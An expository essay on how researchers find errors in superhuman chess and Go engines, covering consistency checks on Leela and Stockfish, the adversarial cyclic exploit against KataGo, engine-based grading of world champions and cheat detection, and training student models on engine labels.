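If two engines misjudge a position in the same way, comparing them won't reveal the error. Researchers have found such errors without a stronger engine, either by checking whether an engine's evaluations of related positions contradict each other or by beating it with a player that is much weaker overall.

### Contradictions between an engine's own answers

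When a tester turns the board round and swaps the colours, an engine's score should change sign but not size. A consistency check turns this kind of expectation into a rule about true values:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) ⇒ Q(y₁, …, yₙ)

The x's are positions and the y's are their true values. P is a relation between the positions that a person can verify, such as one being the colour-swapped copy of the other. Q is a relation that the true values must satisfy when P holds, such as y₂ = −y₁. The tester doesn't know the true values, so they use the engine's evaluations instead. If P holds and Q fails, at least one evaluation is wrong, but the check doesn't show which. Software testers call this method metamorphic testing and use it when they have no reliable way to determine the correct output, which is known as the oracle problem.

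Lukas Fluri, Daniel Paleka and Florian Tramèr ran four such checks on Leela for *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*:

- If a player has only one legal move, the position has the same value before and after it.
- If a position has no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board doesn't change its value.
- If the two sides swap pieces and the board is turned round to match, the value for the player to move stays the same.
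- If the engine's recommended move really is the best one, playing it doesn't change the value.

Three of the checks used 400,000 positions from a database of games. Pawnless positions are rare in master games, so the researchers generated 200,000 of them and recorded the largest disagreement over seven random rotations and reflections of each. Leela searched 400 nodes per position. On Leela's scale from −1 to 1, a difference of 0.5 is half the distance between a draw and a win.

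| Check | Positions | Difference above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated or reflected board | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swapped colours | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | Under 0.01% |

The 0.09% in the first row comes to about 180 boards. Leela did best with swapped colours, probably because its network receives every position from the viewpoint of the player to move, so the swap hardly changes the input.

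The checks on forced and recommended moves have some of the benefit of deeper search, because the second evaluation starts one half-move further into the game. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to 0% because White now had a chance to mate. The mating line shows that the 68% estimate was wrong, which the check alone could not establish. Rotating the board doesn't advance the game, so a disagreement between evaluations of the original and rotated boards can't come from looking further ahead.

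More search reduced the contradictions, but slowly. With eight times as many nodes, the number of contradictions fell by a factor of 3 to 6.6. If the trend continued, a tenfold reduction would take roughly 13 to 80 times as many nodes.

Random sampling is also an inefficient way to find the worst cases. The researchers tested Leela at 1,600 nodes with a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters positions to increase the disagreement. Between 0.2% and 0.5% of the positions it produced had disagreements above 0.5, compared with 0.05% of random positions. Random sampling may therefore give a reassuring failure rate even when much worse positions are easy to find.

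Stockfish also failed all four checks, both with its neural network and with its old hand-written evaluation, although most of its differences were 0.25 or less. Passing the checks would not have proved much, since an engine that scored every position as 0.00 would always be consistent.

### Is a contradiction a fault?

According to *Beyond Accuracy*, Méndez and colleagues ran similar tests on Stockfish in 2023, using more than 40,000 positions, and found notable deviations for every rule they tried. Martin, Khelladi and colleagues repeated the study in *Re-evaluating Metamorphic Testing of Chess Engines* (2025) and questioned its conclusions.

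The researchers first reproduced the results with the same settings, using Stockfish 15 at depth 10. When they swapped the colours, about 31% of positions failed a strict tolerance of a tenth of a pawn, and about 10% failed a loose tolerance of a whole pawn. Both tests allowed larger differences when the scores were high. But the original dataset included random positions and mate problems, and depth 10 is far below what serious players use. The researchers interviewed four titled players, who all said depth 10 wasn't enough for any purpose.

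The main example comes from one of Magnus Carlsen's games. At depth 20, Stockfish 15 scored the position at +0.66, a slight advantage for White. It scored the colour-swapped copy at −2.17, a decisive advantage for Black. To match, the second score should have been −0.66. The scores differ by 1.51 in size, so at least one of them was off by 0.75 or more, whatever the right score was.

Under a medium tolerance, the two scores matched at every depth from 12 to 19, did not match at depths 20, 22 and 24, and then matched from 25 to 30. An analyst who stopped at depth 19 would have thought the score was stable.

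Martin and colleagues then took 200 realistic positions with more than seven pieces and let Stockfish search each for up to 15 minutes. In every position, the contradictions stopped beyond some depth. They conclude that such a depth exists for any position, but 200 positions can't establish that. Even if 1% of all positions were exceptions, a sample of this size could easily contain none, and Leela's largest contradictions were much rarer than that. A contradiction might also have returned in a longer search, as one did at depth 20 in Carlsen's game.

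Searching deeper didn't help on every kind of position. On the original dataset, going from depth 10 to depth 15 or 20 raised the failure rate for swapped colours by about seven percentage points on average. The improvement appeared at depth 20 on 21,000 positions from real Lichess games, where reflecting the board left to right almost never produced a difference of more than 0.30.

The researchers also changed Stockfish's code to find the cause. Stockfish generates legal moves in a different order on a mirrored board. It searches moves late in its list less deeply, so a different order can change the score, whereas in plain alpha-beta search it would affect only the speed. They made the engine consider matching moves in the same order on both boards and counted how many of the differences for swapped colours disappeared completely.

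| Positions | Depth 10 | Depth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 95% | 10% |
| From Lichess games | 64% | 5% |

Move order therefore explains most of the contradictions at depth 10 but few at depth 20, at least by this strict measure. Move order explains about half at depth 20 if the remaining difference only has to be below 0.4. The largest differences came from positions where Stockfish found a forced mate on one board and missed it on the other. This happened in more than 3% of the random positions and 0.4% of the Lichess ones. Some of these cases still have no explanation.

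Martin and colleagues consider the behaviour a feature rather than a bug, because any order of moves is arbitrary before the engine has searched them, and a patch that forced the same order would slow the engine without improving its play. They found no sign that Stockfish's developers had acted on the original study.

That is a good reason for the developers to leave the code alone, but it doesn't help a player who reads the score. The scores of +0.66 and −2.17 can't both be good estimates, even if the program did what its developers intended. Players do read scores at these depths. One of those interviewed said that chess.com's analysis ran Stockfish to depth 18. A contradiction is probably best treated as a sign that the search is too short, and usually not as a bug in the program.

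Comparing a position's score with that of its mirror image could be a useful way to find scores that haven't settled. Searching the mirrored position takes as much computation as repeating the original search, but it changes the order in which the engine examines moves. A simple repeat rarely exposes the problem, because Stockfish returns exactly the same result every time when it runs on a single thread, and the five repeated searches of Plaskett's puzzle hardly differed.

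The rule behind a check also has to be right. Méndez and colleagues assumed in one of their rules that replacing a rook or bishop with a queen can never make a position worse for its owner. There are exceptions, since players sometimes promote a pawn to a rook because a queen would give stalemate. *Beyond Accuracy* also used mirrored boards and had to remove castling rights from 349 of its 500 left-right reflections, so those pairs were only approximately equivalent. The researchers kept a pair only if Stockfish, the reference engine, gave both positions close scores at depth 10.

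### The cyclic exploit in Go

Symmetry checks miss an error when an engine misjudges a position and all its mirror images in the same way. A systematic blind spot can easily cause this, and the best-known one in a game engine was discovered through games.

In Go, connected stones of one colour form a group, and the opponent captures the group by occupying every empty point next to it. A surrounded group can survive if it encloses enough secure space. Strong players must constantly judge which groups are safe.

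In the exploit, KataGo surrounds a small group of the attacker's stones with a ring of its own. The attacker then surrounds the ring from the outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but doesn't take them, and the attacker eventually captures it. The loss is usually large enough to decide the game.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) found errors in KataGo's play by training a program, the adversary, purely to beat it. They tested the adversary against the strongest KataGo network available when they ran their main experiments.

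| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Won by the adversary |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The researchers estimate that KataGo with 4,096 visits is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million visits is about 2,400 times as much search and takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. With only 50 games played at that setting, the adversary's true win rate could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%, so the drop from 82% to 72% could be due to chance. The drop from 97.3% to 72% is too large to be chance, so the extra search did help.

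The adversary is a poor Go player that loses to human amateurs, yet it beats KataGo, which beats professionals. No single Elo scale can describe these results, because it would have to rate the adversary both above KataGo and below an amateur. Someone looking only for stronger players to test KataGo would never have chosen this opponent.

KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and this estimate often collapsed only one move before it lost the ring. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, KataGo can stay confident for many moves after the game is irreversibly lost.

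### Why a longer search was a poor referee

Suppose an analyst doubts KataGo's 99% estimate and runs the same network for ten million visits. If the ring is doomed but the capture is still far away, the value network rates most positions the search reaches as wins, so the average stays high. If the policy network also treats the ring as safe, the search rarely examines the moves that would save it or the attacker's moves against it.

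Wang and colleagues found that KataGo evaluated decisive positions more accurately with more visits, and at ten million visits it avoided defeat in 28% of the games. Once a search reaches the capture, it no longer depends on the network's evaluation of the ring. But the deeper search is least reliable as a reference in the positions where the engine is wrong, because both depend on the same evaluation of whether the ring is safe.

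A different Go engine would not have been much more reliable for judging moves. Human players have used the exploit to beat ELF OpenGo, FineArt, Leela Zero (a Go program, not the chess engine) and Sai. The original adversary had trained only against KataGo, but without any adjustment it won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo.

KataGo's own estimates eventually reveal the mistake. The adversary's move can't lower the true value of KataGo's position, so if the estimate falls from 99% to almost nothing after that move, at least one of the two estimates was badly wrong. This consistency check needs no stronger engine, but it can't detect the error until the estimate collapses, when the game may already be lost.

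The rules are a better standard because they determine when stones are captured and who has won, and anyone can replay the game to confirm both. A lost game alone doesn't prove that KataGo ever had a winning position. The strongest evidence that it did comes from games it started with a large advantage. A Go expert on the team learned the exploit from the adversary's games and beat a KataGo bot even after giving it nine extra stones at the start. The researchers say a human professional with nine extra stones would almost never lose to anyone.

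The same expert won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He also beat KataGo without computer help when it used 100,000 visits per move. Human players can follow these games because the critical question is whether the attacker will capture one particular group. They can also say where KataGo should have saved that group. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) describes the defence as easy to explain to novices.

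The exploit led to positions where KataGo's mistake was simple enough for people to see, and finding such positions took a large amount of computing. Amateurs are still not good judges of KataGo's quiet moves.

### Using a deeper search as the examiner

A search for blind spots can also start from ordinary game positions. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues took positions from recorded Go games and added one or two stones that should make no difference, usually inside territory one player already controlled. They then looked for cases where the extra stones made an engine misjudge the position or choose a losing move.

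KataGo itself, running 800 simulations, was the reference for deciding which stones were meaningless and which moves were wrong. In this role it was called the examiner. A stone counted as meaningless if it changed the examiner's estimated win rate by no more than ten percentage points compared with passing. Most of the tested agents used only their networks, and those that searched ran far fewer simulations than the examiner.

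The examiner could be fooled too, since it used the same kind of network. The researchers therefore gave it a hint, which was the best move from the position before they added the stones. They made the examiner look at the position after that move and used its result if it gave a higher value:

V(s′) = max(V(s′), 1 − V(s′ after the hinted move))

Here s′ is the position with the extra stones, and the right-hand V(s′) is the examiner's value without the hint. Subtracting from 1 changes the viewpoint, because the opponent moves next. The hint makes up for a weakness in the deeper search, and it works because the original best move should still be good after a harmless stone is added.

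In a test on 19 AlphaGo Zero self-play games, adding two stones caused KataGo with 50 simulations to make a large error in its win estimate in 58% of the games and to choose a losing move in 68%. More search generally made such errors harder to find, but very small searches were sometimes no better than the network alone.

Three amateurs then reviewed 100 of the examples. They quickly confirmed that the added stones were meaningless in 90% of cases, and accepted the other 10% after more thought and discussion. They recognised the resulting move as wrong in every case where the network had played without search, but in only 70% of cases where the engine had searched. A short search removes the most obvious blunders, so the ones that remain are harder for a person to see.

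A weak player can confirm some of a strong player's mistakes. In NoGo, a related game with no human experts, the researchers replaced the amateurs with an older type of engine that had lost all 1,000 games against the network under test. That engine could still verify mistakes the researchers found in 10 of 20 self-play games.

Wang and colleagues object that the positions with added stones are unrealistic. The engine's input includes the recent moves, so with the added stones the engine appears to have just played a pointless move. An opponent who could force it to play there would have easier ways to win. Lan and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't steer a game towards their positions.

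Wang and colleagues' first adversary tricked KataGo into passing too early, which ended the game while some dead stones were still on the board. It won 99.9% of games against the network without search, but only because the scoring rules counted those stones as alive. Lan and colleagues object that players normally remove dead stones before counting, in which case KataGo would have won. With early passing banned, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its games. The cyclic exploit, which Wang's team found later, doesn't depend on this scoring rule because the attacker captures the ring.

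The most important difference between the methods is which errors they can find. An examiner with 800 simulations can identify mistakes made by shorter searches if the longer search or a hint corrects them. It would probably have missed KataGo's misjudgement of the ring, which often persisted even with more than ten thousand times as much search.

Lan and colleagues also found a partial remedy that did not use a deeper search. They noticed that the network relied too heavily on the last move played, so they averaged its move choices over two different orders of the recent moves. This reduced the success rate of one-stone attacks from 84% to 58%, whereas a search with 25 simulations had reduced it only to 79%.

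### Attempts to repair KataGo

In December 2022, KataGo's developers set 0.08% of its training games to start from positions in which the cyclic exploit was under way, and they later raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. By May 2023, the network won 94.1% of 2,000 games against the original adversary even without search, according to *Adversarial policies in Go*.

The improvement didn't extend to new versions of the attack. When researchers trained the adversary further against the updated networks, it found rings of different shapes that KataGo still misjudged. *Beyond the Board*, a summary of the later experiments, reports that one new adversary beat the December 2023 network in 27% of games at 65,536 visits. The developers added examples from that adversary to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another that succeeded against the next version.

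They also tested two defences of their own. The first put KataGo through nine rounds of training, each against an attacker that had just learned to beat it. The second was a new Go engine trained with a vision transformer, a type of network that can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that the older convolutional networks might cause the weakness, because they learn to judge a group's safety from local patterns that fail on large rings.

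| Network under attack | Visits per move | Won by the newly trained cyclic attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, May 2023 | 100,000 | 17.5% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds of defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The rates don't show a trend in KataGo's robustness, because each network faced a different attacker. The May 2024 network may have been harder to beat than its predecessor but faced a better attacker. The 17.5% figure comes from only 40 games. But every defence left a weakness that remained even with far more search than KataGo needs to play at a superhuman level.

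Deeper search reduced some of the newly discovered weaknesses. In the "gift attack", KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating an earlier board position then stops it from capturing back. This attacker won 91% of games against the December 2023 network at 512 visits but did much worse at high visit counts. Another attacker won 81% of games against the network with nine rounds of defence at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096. A longer search by the same engine would be a reasonable way to judge most of these mistakes. To tell such weaknesses from ones that persist, an analyst has to measure how the attack's win rate changes as visits increase.

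The vision transformer failed too, so convolutional networks are unlikely to explain the whole problem. It was weaker than KataGo, though the researchers estimate that it reached the level of top human players with 32,768 visits. They now suspect training by self-play. If neither copy of the engine recognises the danger to a ring, neither will attack one, and the games will contain few examples to learn from. They haven't tested this directly, and they don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

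Tseng and colleagues found that defending against a known attack takes little computing compared with finding a new one. They suggest that training on a large enough variety of attacks might eventually work as a defense. In their nine-round experiment, however, producing the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. No one seems to have published a test of a newly trained attacker against the networks of 2025 or 2026, so it is unclear how robust the current version is. Its move to transformer networks is little reassurance, because the vision transformer also fared poorly. If the developers have continued to train on ring positions, attacks may have become rarer or harder to find. Good results against the old adversaries wouldn't show that the current version is robust, because the earlier networks also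 learned to beat the attacks in their training and then lost to new ones.

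## Ranking players and training models with a fallible engine

An engine's mistake matters a great deal to someone checking a single move. But an engine that is often wrong can still be good enough for averaging over thousands of moves, or for producing labels to train another program, if its mistakes don't favour one side of the comparison.

### Ranking the world champions

Chess players argue about who was the greatest champion, but most of the candidates never played each other. In *Computer Analysis of Chess Champions*, Guid and Bratko compared the fourteen classical champions up to 2006 by having the engine Crafty grade their moves in 1,397 title-match games, which contained over 37,000 positions. Crafty searched 12 plies, or 13 in endgames. It skipped the first 11 moves of each game, where modern players benefit from a century of opening theory.

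The main measure was the average evaluation loss:

mean loss = Σ |V(best move) − V(move played)| / number of moves

The researchers excluded positions where both moves scored more than two pawns in either side's favor, because a player who is clearly winning often prefers a safe move to the best one.

They also measured how complex each champion's positions were by adding up the gap between Crafty's best and second-best moves each time its first choice changed between depths 2 and 12. They then estimated what each champion would have lost per move in positions of average complexity.

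| Champion | Mean loss (pawns) | Complexity | Mean loss at average complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capablanca | 0.101 | 0.275 | 0.111 |
| Kramnik | 0.106 | 0.323 | 0.105 |
| Karpov | 0.128 | 0.309 | 0.129 |
| Kasparov | 0.129 | 0.319 | 0.130 |
| Fischer | 0.138 | 0.380 | 0.137 |
| Tal | 0.149 | 0.403 | 0.146 |
| Steinitz | 0.230 | 0.410 | 0.222 |

José Raúl Capablanca came first on the main measure, but his positions were the simplest, and Vladimir Kramnik overtook him after the adjustment for difficulty. That adjustment also depends on Crafty, so a position counts as simple if a 12-ply search misses what makes it difficult.

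### Can a weaker engine grade a stronger player?

Crafty was rated about 2620, lower than several of the champions. Riis (2006), in *Computer analysis of world champions*, argued that the method measured which champion played most like Crafty. Crafty itself would rank first with a loss of zero, and he expected much stronger engines to rank below it.

Riis cited a crushing bishop move that Garry Kasparov played against Nigel Short in 2001. Crafty, searching 12 plies deep, scored it more than two pawns below its first choice and did not rank it in its top 20. Riis also cited Bobby Fischer's rook capture against Bent Larsen, which he considered the only clear win. Crafty scored it 0.41 pawns below its first choice.

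Neither game was part of a title match, so neither affected the ranking. Even if one had been, a two-pawn error would have added less than 0.001 to a champion's mean loss, because the sample averages about 2,600 positions per champion. To account for Kasparov's whole deficit against Capablanca, Crafty would have had to make an error of this size about once every 70 moves. Smaller but more frequent errors could also account for it.

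Other readers had also objected that Crafty was weaker than the players it graded. Guid and Bratko answered them in a letter that appeared alongside Riis's review but was not a response to it. They argued that a grader doesn't have to be stronger than the players. In their simplified model, every position has one best move and n inferior ones. A player finds the best move with probability p and the engine finds it with probability q. Their mistakes are independent and spread evenly over the inferior moves. The engine then agrees with the player at a rate of

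p′ = p · q + (1 − p)(1 − q) / n

The first term covers positions where the player and the engine both find the best move, and the second covers those where they make the same mistake. With q = 0.7 and n = 10, players who find the best move 90%, 80% and 70% of the time agree with the engine 63.3%, 56.6% and 49.9% of the time. These agreement rates understate how often the players find the best move, but they rank the players correctly.

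The formula preserves the order whenever q is greater than 1/(n + 1), which here means whenever the engine does better than picking one of the 11 moves at random. But a poor engine needs more data. Separating the 90% and 80% players by two standard errors takes about 430 positions from each player when q = 0.7 and about 8,300 when q = 0.2.

All of this depends on players' mistakes being independent of the engine's. A player who finds the best move 70% of the time agrees with the engine 49.9% of the time if their mistakes are unrelated to the engine's, and 100% of the time if they are a copy of the engine. Riis was therefore right about where Crafty itself would rank. Whether he was right about the champions depends on how similar their play was to Crafty's.

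### When errors cancel and when they don't

Because a loss can't be negative, small occasional engine errors don't quite cancel out over so many positions, though Guid and Bratko expected them to. A player who finds the best move gets a loss of zero when the engine picks the same move and a positive loss when it doesn't. An imperfect engine therefore overstates good players' losses on average, and the ranking is reliable only if it overstates them by about the same amount for each player.

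Suppose an attacking player has a true mean loss of 0.10 pawns per move and a quiet player has one of 0.12. The engine overstates both losses by 0.05 on average, with a random scatter of 0.5 pawns per move. After 100 moves, the scatter shifts each player's average by about 0.05, more than the 0.02 gap between them. After 10,000 moves, it shifts the average by about 0.005, and the attacker is almost certain to rank ahead.

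Now suppose the engine also scores every sound sacrifice as a one-pawn mistake, because it doesn't search deep enough to find the moves that justify it. The attacker makes one sound sacrifice every 25 moves and the quiet player makes one every 200.

| | Attacker | Quiet player | Better score |
|---|---|---|---|
| True mean loss | 0.100 | 0.120 | Attacker |
| With the same average overcharge | 0.150 | 0.170 | Attacker |
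| With an extra pawn charged for each sacrifice | 0.190 | 0.175 | Quiet player |

Analysing more games makes the wrong ranking in the last row more certain. The adjustment for complexity would help only if the engine's analysis identified these positions as complex.

### Did the ranking survive stronger engines?

Guid, Perez and Bratko (2008) repeated the analysis with Crafty at every depth from 2 to 12. They concluded that if two champions' scores differed significantly, more search or a stronger engine was unlikely to change their order. Capablanca, Max Euwe and Wilhelm Steinitz each kept the same rank at every depth. When they drew 100 random samples of 500 positions, Capablanca had the best score in 95% of the combinations of sample and depth.

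Guid and Bratko's *Using Heuristic-Search Based Engines for Estimating Human Skill at Chess* describes further tests from 2011 with three stronger engines, Shredder, Rybka 2 and Rybka 3. Each engine graded the same three champions and a control group of over 20,000 positions from the other champions. At every search depth, all three engines ranked Capablanca first, followed by the control group, then Euwe, then Steinitz.

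The engines agreed much less about individual positions. Ten programs searching 12 plies scored one position from a 1914 game between Emanuel Lasker and Capablanca anywhere from −0.35 to +0.20, a range more than five times Capablanca's mean loss. Part of such a disagreement doesn't affect the ranking, because a loss compares the scores of two moves from the same position, and an error that shifts both equally cancels out.

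Champions with similar scores changed places between engines. Crafty ranked Karpov above Kasparov at every depth, but Rybka 3 ranked Kasparov higher. Fischer scored significantly better under Rybka 3 than under Crafty. *Chess Performance Benchmarking* points out that the rankings also varied with search depth, and says that Crafty's ability to rank stronger players needs justification.

The tests are good evidence that Crafty's random errors didn't determine the broad order. They are weaker evidence against bias, because all four engines could undervalue the same kind of attack, and searching deeper may not correct that. Fischer's improvement suggests that at least some champions' scores depended on how accurately the engine evaluated their style of play.

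Comparing mean losses with game results avoids that problem. In the original study, the difference between two opponents' mean losses had a rank correlation of 0.89 with the result of the game. Crafty also graded five stronger programs in matches against top players, and their mean losses ranged from 0.062 to 0.090, all lower than Capablanca's. This contradicts the idea that Crafty would give worse scores to any player stronger than itself. But each program played only four to eight games, and programs may play more like Crafty than people do.

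Later rankings used far more computing. Friedel (2017), in *Ranking chess players according to the quality of their moves*, describes one by Jean-Marc Alliot that covered over two million positions from 26,000 games. Alliot's ranking predicted that Magnus Carlsen would beat Vasily Smyslov by 57 to 43.

### From rankings to accusations

The statistical model that Kenneth Regan describes in *Depth of Satisficing* turns an engine's scores into the probability that a particular player chooses each move. It gives every move a weight

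u = exp(−(δ / s)^c)

where δ is the move's evaluation loss, after some rescaling. The parameter s measures how small a difference the player can detect, and a lower value means a more sensitive player. The parameter c measures consistency, and a higher value means fewer large mistakes.

Suppose that three moves have losses of 0, 0.1 and 0.3 and, as a simplification, that their probabilities are proportional to their weights. With s = 0.1 and c = 0.5, the player chooses the moves 65%, 24% and 11% of the time. A more sensitive player with s = 0.05 chooses them 75%, 18% and 6% of the time. Researchers can fit s and c to a player's games and use these values to estimate the player's strength without looking at the results of the games.

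The same kind of model can estimate how often an honest player should agree with an engine, which helps catch people who secretly use one. *How Much Can a Few Engine Moves Help?* (Keren, 2026) reports that Chess.com closes about 100,000 accounts a month for violating its fair-play rules. Early detection methods compared a player's moves with the engine's top choices. Regan and his collaborators also accounted for the player's strength and the difficulty of the positions.

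Without those corrections, the comparison is unfair to some players. One reader who responded to the champions study pointed out that matching an engine's moves isn't proof of computer help, since a player with good judgement will often match it in simple positions. Everyone finds a forced recapture, so agreement there isn't evidence. Matching a strange move that few humans would consider is much better evidence, even if the move is bad. The engine's mistakes are useful here because an honest player is unlikely to repeat them.

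Accusing a player of cheating requires a much higher standard of proof than ranking players does. Suppose a model predicts that an honest player of a certain rating will match the engine in 55% of 250 positions, or about 138 times, with a standard deviation of about 8. A player who matches it 165 times is 3.5 standard deviations above the prediction. An honest player would match it at least that often in about one in 4,300 tournaments, so a site that used this threshold to check 100,000 honest performances would flag about 23 of them.

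If this player's style suits the engine and their true rate is 60%, the same result is only 1.9 standard deviations above expectation and occurs about once in 38 tournaments. An error of five percentage points in the model makes a false accusation more than 100 times as likely. Such errors might largely cancel in a study of thousands of players, but not in a case against one player.

The test can also miss cheaters. Detection methods often rely on finding many excellent moves that are hard to see, but Keren found that a few well-timed engine moves can substantially improve a player's results.

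### Stockfish as a teacher

Researchers also use engine scores to train other programs. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, took positions from 10 million Lichess games and had Stockfish 16 score every legal move, spending 50 milliseconds on each. This produced 15.3 billion scores and would have taken a single processor about 24 years. They then trained transformers to predict the scores without searching.

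This is a form of distillation, which means training a fast model to reproduce the answers of a slower, better procedure. The researchers compared the largest student, which has 270 million parameters, with its teacher in a tournament and on 10,000 Lichess puzzles. A puzzle counted as solved only if the program found every move of the solution.

| Player | Elo in the tournament | Puzzles solved |
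|---|---|---|
| Student, no search | 2299 | 95.4% |
| AlphaZero, 400 simulations | 2470 | 95.6% |
| Teacher, 50 ms for each legal move | 2711 | 99.8% |
| Stockfish 16, 1.5 s for the whole position | 2935 | 100.0% |

The puzzle scores make the student look closer to its teacher than it was. The student failed about 460 puzzles, compared with about 20 for the teacher. The Elo gap of 412 means the student would score about 9% in a match against the teacher.

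The student reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other bots. The researchers suggest that bots may punish its occasional tactical mistakes more severely, and that the two groups' ratings may not be comparable.

The teacher, Stockfish, was also weaker than it had to be. It spent 50 milliseconds scoring each legal move, or about 1.5 seconds per position, since a position has about 30 legal moves. Stockfish was 224 Elo stronger when it could divide the same total time unevenly among the moves. But spending equal time on each move has the advantage of giving every move its own score, including the bad ones.

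In tests with a smaller model, training on labels from longer Stockfish searches did little to improve performance, even with up to ten times as long per move. The model solved 84.0% of puzzles when trained on labels from 50 milliseconds per move and 83.3% when trained on labels from 500 milliseconds, so label quality apparently did not limit its performance.

Some faults in the labels were systematic, so more data wouldn't remove them. The researchers didn't clear Stockfish's memory between moves, which made its scores less accurate for the moves it considered first. They also labelled every forced mate as a 100% chance of winning. Such labels don't distinguish a mate in three from a mate in five, and the student trained on them sometimes switched between plans in winning positions and failed to win. In games, the researchers worked around this by using Stockfish's choice when the student's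 top five moves all scored above 99% and Stockfish confirmed this.

### Labels that nobody can reproduce

Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained a model of the same size on the best moves from this dataset. They couldn't regenerate the labels because the amount Stockfish searches in 50 milliseconds depends on the chip, and Stockfish 17 had replaced version 16. Limiting nodes instead of time would have removed the dependence on the chip, but not on the version.

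On 100 positions, Stockfish 17 chose the same move as the old labels 61% of the time with 50 milliseconds per move, 63% at depth 20 and 64% at depth 30. With so few positions, these differences could easily be due to chance. On 1,000 puzzles, where usually only one move works, Stockfish 17 found the right first move about 99% of the time at all but the shallowest setting. So many of its disagreements with the old labels were probably between moves of similar value.

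Their student matched Stockfish 17 at depth 20 in 57% of the same 100 positions, almost as often as Stockfish 17 matched the old labels. But it found the right first move in only 68% of the puzzles, and its rating in fast games on Lichess was about 1550, slightly below that of the typical player there. A high rate of agreement in ordinary positions can make a model seem close to Stockfish's level even when it often fails in the positions that decide games.

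### Can a student exceed its teacher?

Ruoss and colleagues thought their method was unlikely to produce a model much better than the engine that labelled its data. Their model learned which moves are good only from those labels. A model that starts with some knowledge of the game may be able to do better.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI tested this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), using language models from the GPT-4 family. One of their tasks was to find the first move of a chess puzzle. They trained a small model on correct solutions, had it label more puzzles, and trained a larger model on those imperfect labels. They also trained the larger model on correct solutions to see how well it could do, and measured the share of the gap that it recovered:

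performance gap recovered = (student − weak teacher) / (strong ceiling − weak teacher)

If the teacher solves 40% of puzzles, the student 55% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 15/40, or about 38%, of the gap. In the chess experiments, students recovered more than 40% when they were only slightly larger than their teachers, and almost nothing when the teacher was one of the smallest models. For a given teacher, larger students recovered a smaller share. The students' earlier training had included chess games, so the labels were not their only source of information about chess.

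Later work showed that a student can also surpass its sources by combining them. According to Mészáros and colleagues, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained a transformer to predict moves from a large collection of games, and it played better than any player in the collection. This happened partly because different players make different mistakes. If three players each independently find the best move 70% of the time, at least two of them find it 78% of the time. A later analysis added that a model can combine the strengths of players who are good at different things.

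A student model trained on one engine's labels can reduce the effect of scattered errors by learning what similar positions have in common. But if the engine undervalues a type of sacrifice throughout the data, the labels contain nothing to correct that error.

Agreement with the teacher can't show whether a student has surpassed it. If the teacher finds the best move 70% of the time, a perfect student agrees with it only 70% of the time, while an exact copy always agrees. OpenAI's researchers could measure the improvement because they had puzzle solutions that didn't come from the weak teacher. Games between student and teacher can also show which is stronger overall, but finding the mistakes they share requires an outside reference such as a tablebase.

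## Amplification: the same model with more compute as the teacher

Ruoss and colleagues took their labels from Stockfish, a separate program. DeepMind gave AlphaZero the rules of the game and no outside teacher, and trained its network on the moves that its own search rated highest and the results of games it played against itself.

### AlphaZero's training loop

Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, start from a network with random parameters and repeat the following steps:

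1. AlphaZero plays a game against itself. In each position, the network guides a Monte Carlo tree search.
2. The share of visits each move receives becomes a probability. These probabilities are called π, and AlphaZero uses them to choose its move.
3. When the game ends, the rules determine the result z, which is +1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its move probabilities p get closer to π and its value estimate v gets closer to z. The next games use the adjusted network.

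The adjustment reduces this loss:

l = (z − v)² − π · log p + c‖θ‖²

The last term keeps the network's parameters θ small, and its constant c has nothing to do with the exploration constant in the search.

Suppose the network gives three moves probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and a search of 100 visits gives them 20, 70 and 10 visits. The cross-entropy term in the training loss is then 1.18, and it falls to its minimum of 0.80 if the network learns to match the search's proportions. The next search then starts by favouring the second move, so it can use its visits to examine the moves that follow.

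Suppose the network's value estimate is 0.4 and the player to move loses. The first term is (−1 − 0.4)² = 1.96. If the player to move wins three and loses seven of ten games from similar positions, the estimate that minimises this term across those games is the average result, −0.4.

The target π is only the engine's estimate of the best moves after more search, while z is the game's result under the rules. If the network overrates a certain kind of attack, the search may overrate it too, but the attacker will keep losing games, and v will fall for those positions.

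If DeepMind had used the search's own average value as the target instead of the game result z, a network that scored every position as 0 would have fit its target almost perfectly, because the average of many zeros is zero. The target could differ from 0 only when a search reached the end of a game.

The result of a game can still differ from the true value of the positions in it, because both players are fallible copies of the same engine. KataGo learned from the results of its own games and still misjudged the rings of stones in the cyclic exploit.

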